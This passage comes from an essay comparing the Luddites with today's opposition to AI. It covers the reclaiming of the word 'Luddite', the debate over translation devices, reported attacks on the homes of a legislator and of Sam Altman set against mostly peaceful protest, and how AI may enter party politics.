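The parties eventually divided over wages, strikes and ownership, but none of them campaigned against the power loom. AI could enter party politics in the same way, through taxes on its profits or the rights of workers who use it, while Republicans and Democrats continued to hold similar views of the technology itself.

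### Taking back the name

Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) calls on journalists, academics, teachers and policymakers to stop treating the spread of AI as inevitable and to ask who decides how it is used. The name has also become popular with young people. Northeastern University's *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intellgience?* reports that *The Wall Street Journal* declared 2026 a "Hot Luddite Summer" and that a group of young New Yorkers call themselves the Luddite Club. The club began with teenagers giving up their smartphones, so it objects more to screens and social media than to employers.

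Others, such as the technology investor David Friedberg, still use "Luddite" as an insult. Steven Vallas, a sociologist at Northeastern, calls the word a "cudgel" that makes critics of technology look irrational. That is a practical objection to reclaiming it, because a campaigner who has to start by explaining what the Luddites wanted will lose some of the audience. The Brookings essay also simplifies the history by presenting the Luddites as people who didn't hate technology. That is fair to the knitters, but the croppers wanted to get rid of the shearing frame.

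Jon Bateman, who interviewed Merchant, argued that customers' interests matter too. Professional interpreters are skilled but expensive and hard to schedule, and a good translation device would help many people who could never hire an interpreter. Merchant admitted that he had no general answer. He welcomes AI where it creates a new market, as when a tourist in Japan uses it to read a menu, and worries when it undercuts people who already do the work. This distinction is hard to apply because the same software does both.

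The Luddites' violence is another reason for caution about the name. In April 2026 a legislator in Indianapolis said that someone had fired on his home and left a note reading "no more data centers". Axios reported that around the same time police arrested a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Organized opposition to AI and data centers, however, has mostly meant marches, petitions, lawsuits and votes. The people who take part are no more responsible for such attacks than the knitters who signed the 1812 petition were for Horsfall's murder.

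### Where the parallel holds and where it fails

The Luddite conflict most resembles the one over AI in how it began. Employers chose the machines, the government took their side, and workers objected to lower pay and shoddier goods as much as to the technology. Economic hardship made the machines harder to accept. Sympathy for the workers also spread well beyond the threatened trades, as it may be doing now. Northeastern University cites a Pew survey in which 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024.

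A hosier's frames stood in the knitters' own villages, often in their homes, so knitters could break them and hurt the person who had cut their wages. An employer today rents AI from another company, which may run it a thousand miles away. A town that blocks a data center can protect its water and its electricity bills, but it won't stop a local insurance office from replacing its clerks. AI also affects many more occupations than the shearing frame did, including well-paid ones, and many workers have chosen to use it, while few croppers probably bought a shearing frame to work faster.

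The largest difference between the Luddites and Americans who object to AI is in their political rights. American workers can form unions, though few in private companies belong to one, and almost all adult citizens can vote, so people who object to AI don't need to resort to breaking machines. These rights also make AI less likely to stay outside party politics for as long as the Luddites' grievances did. Tory and Whig leaders could safely ignore the croppers, but Republicans and Democrats have strong reasons to compete for the votes of people who fear for their jobs. That kind of competition made labor a party issue in Britain.
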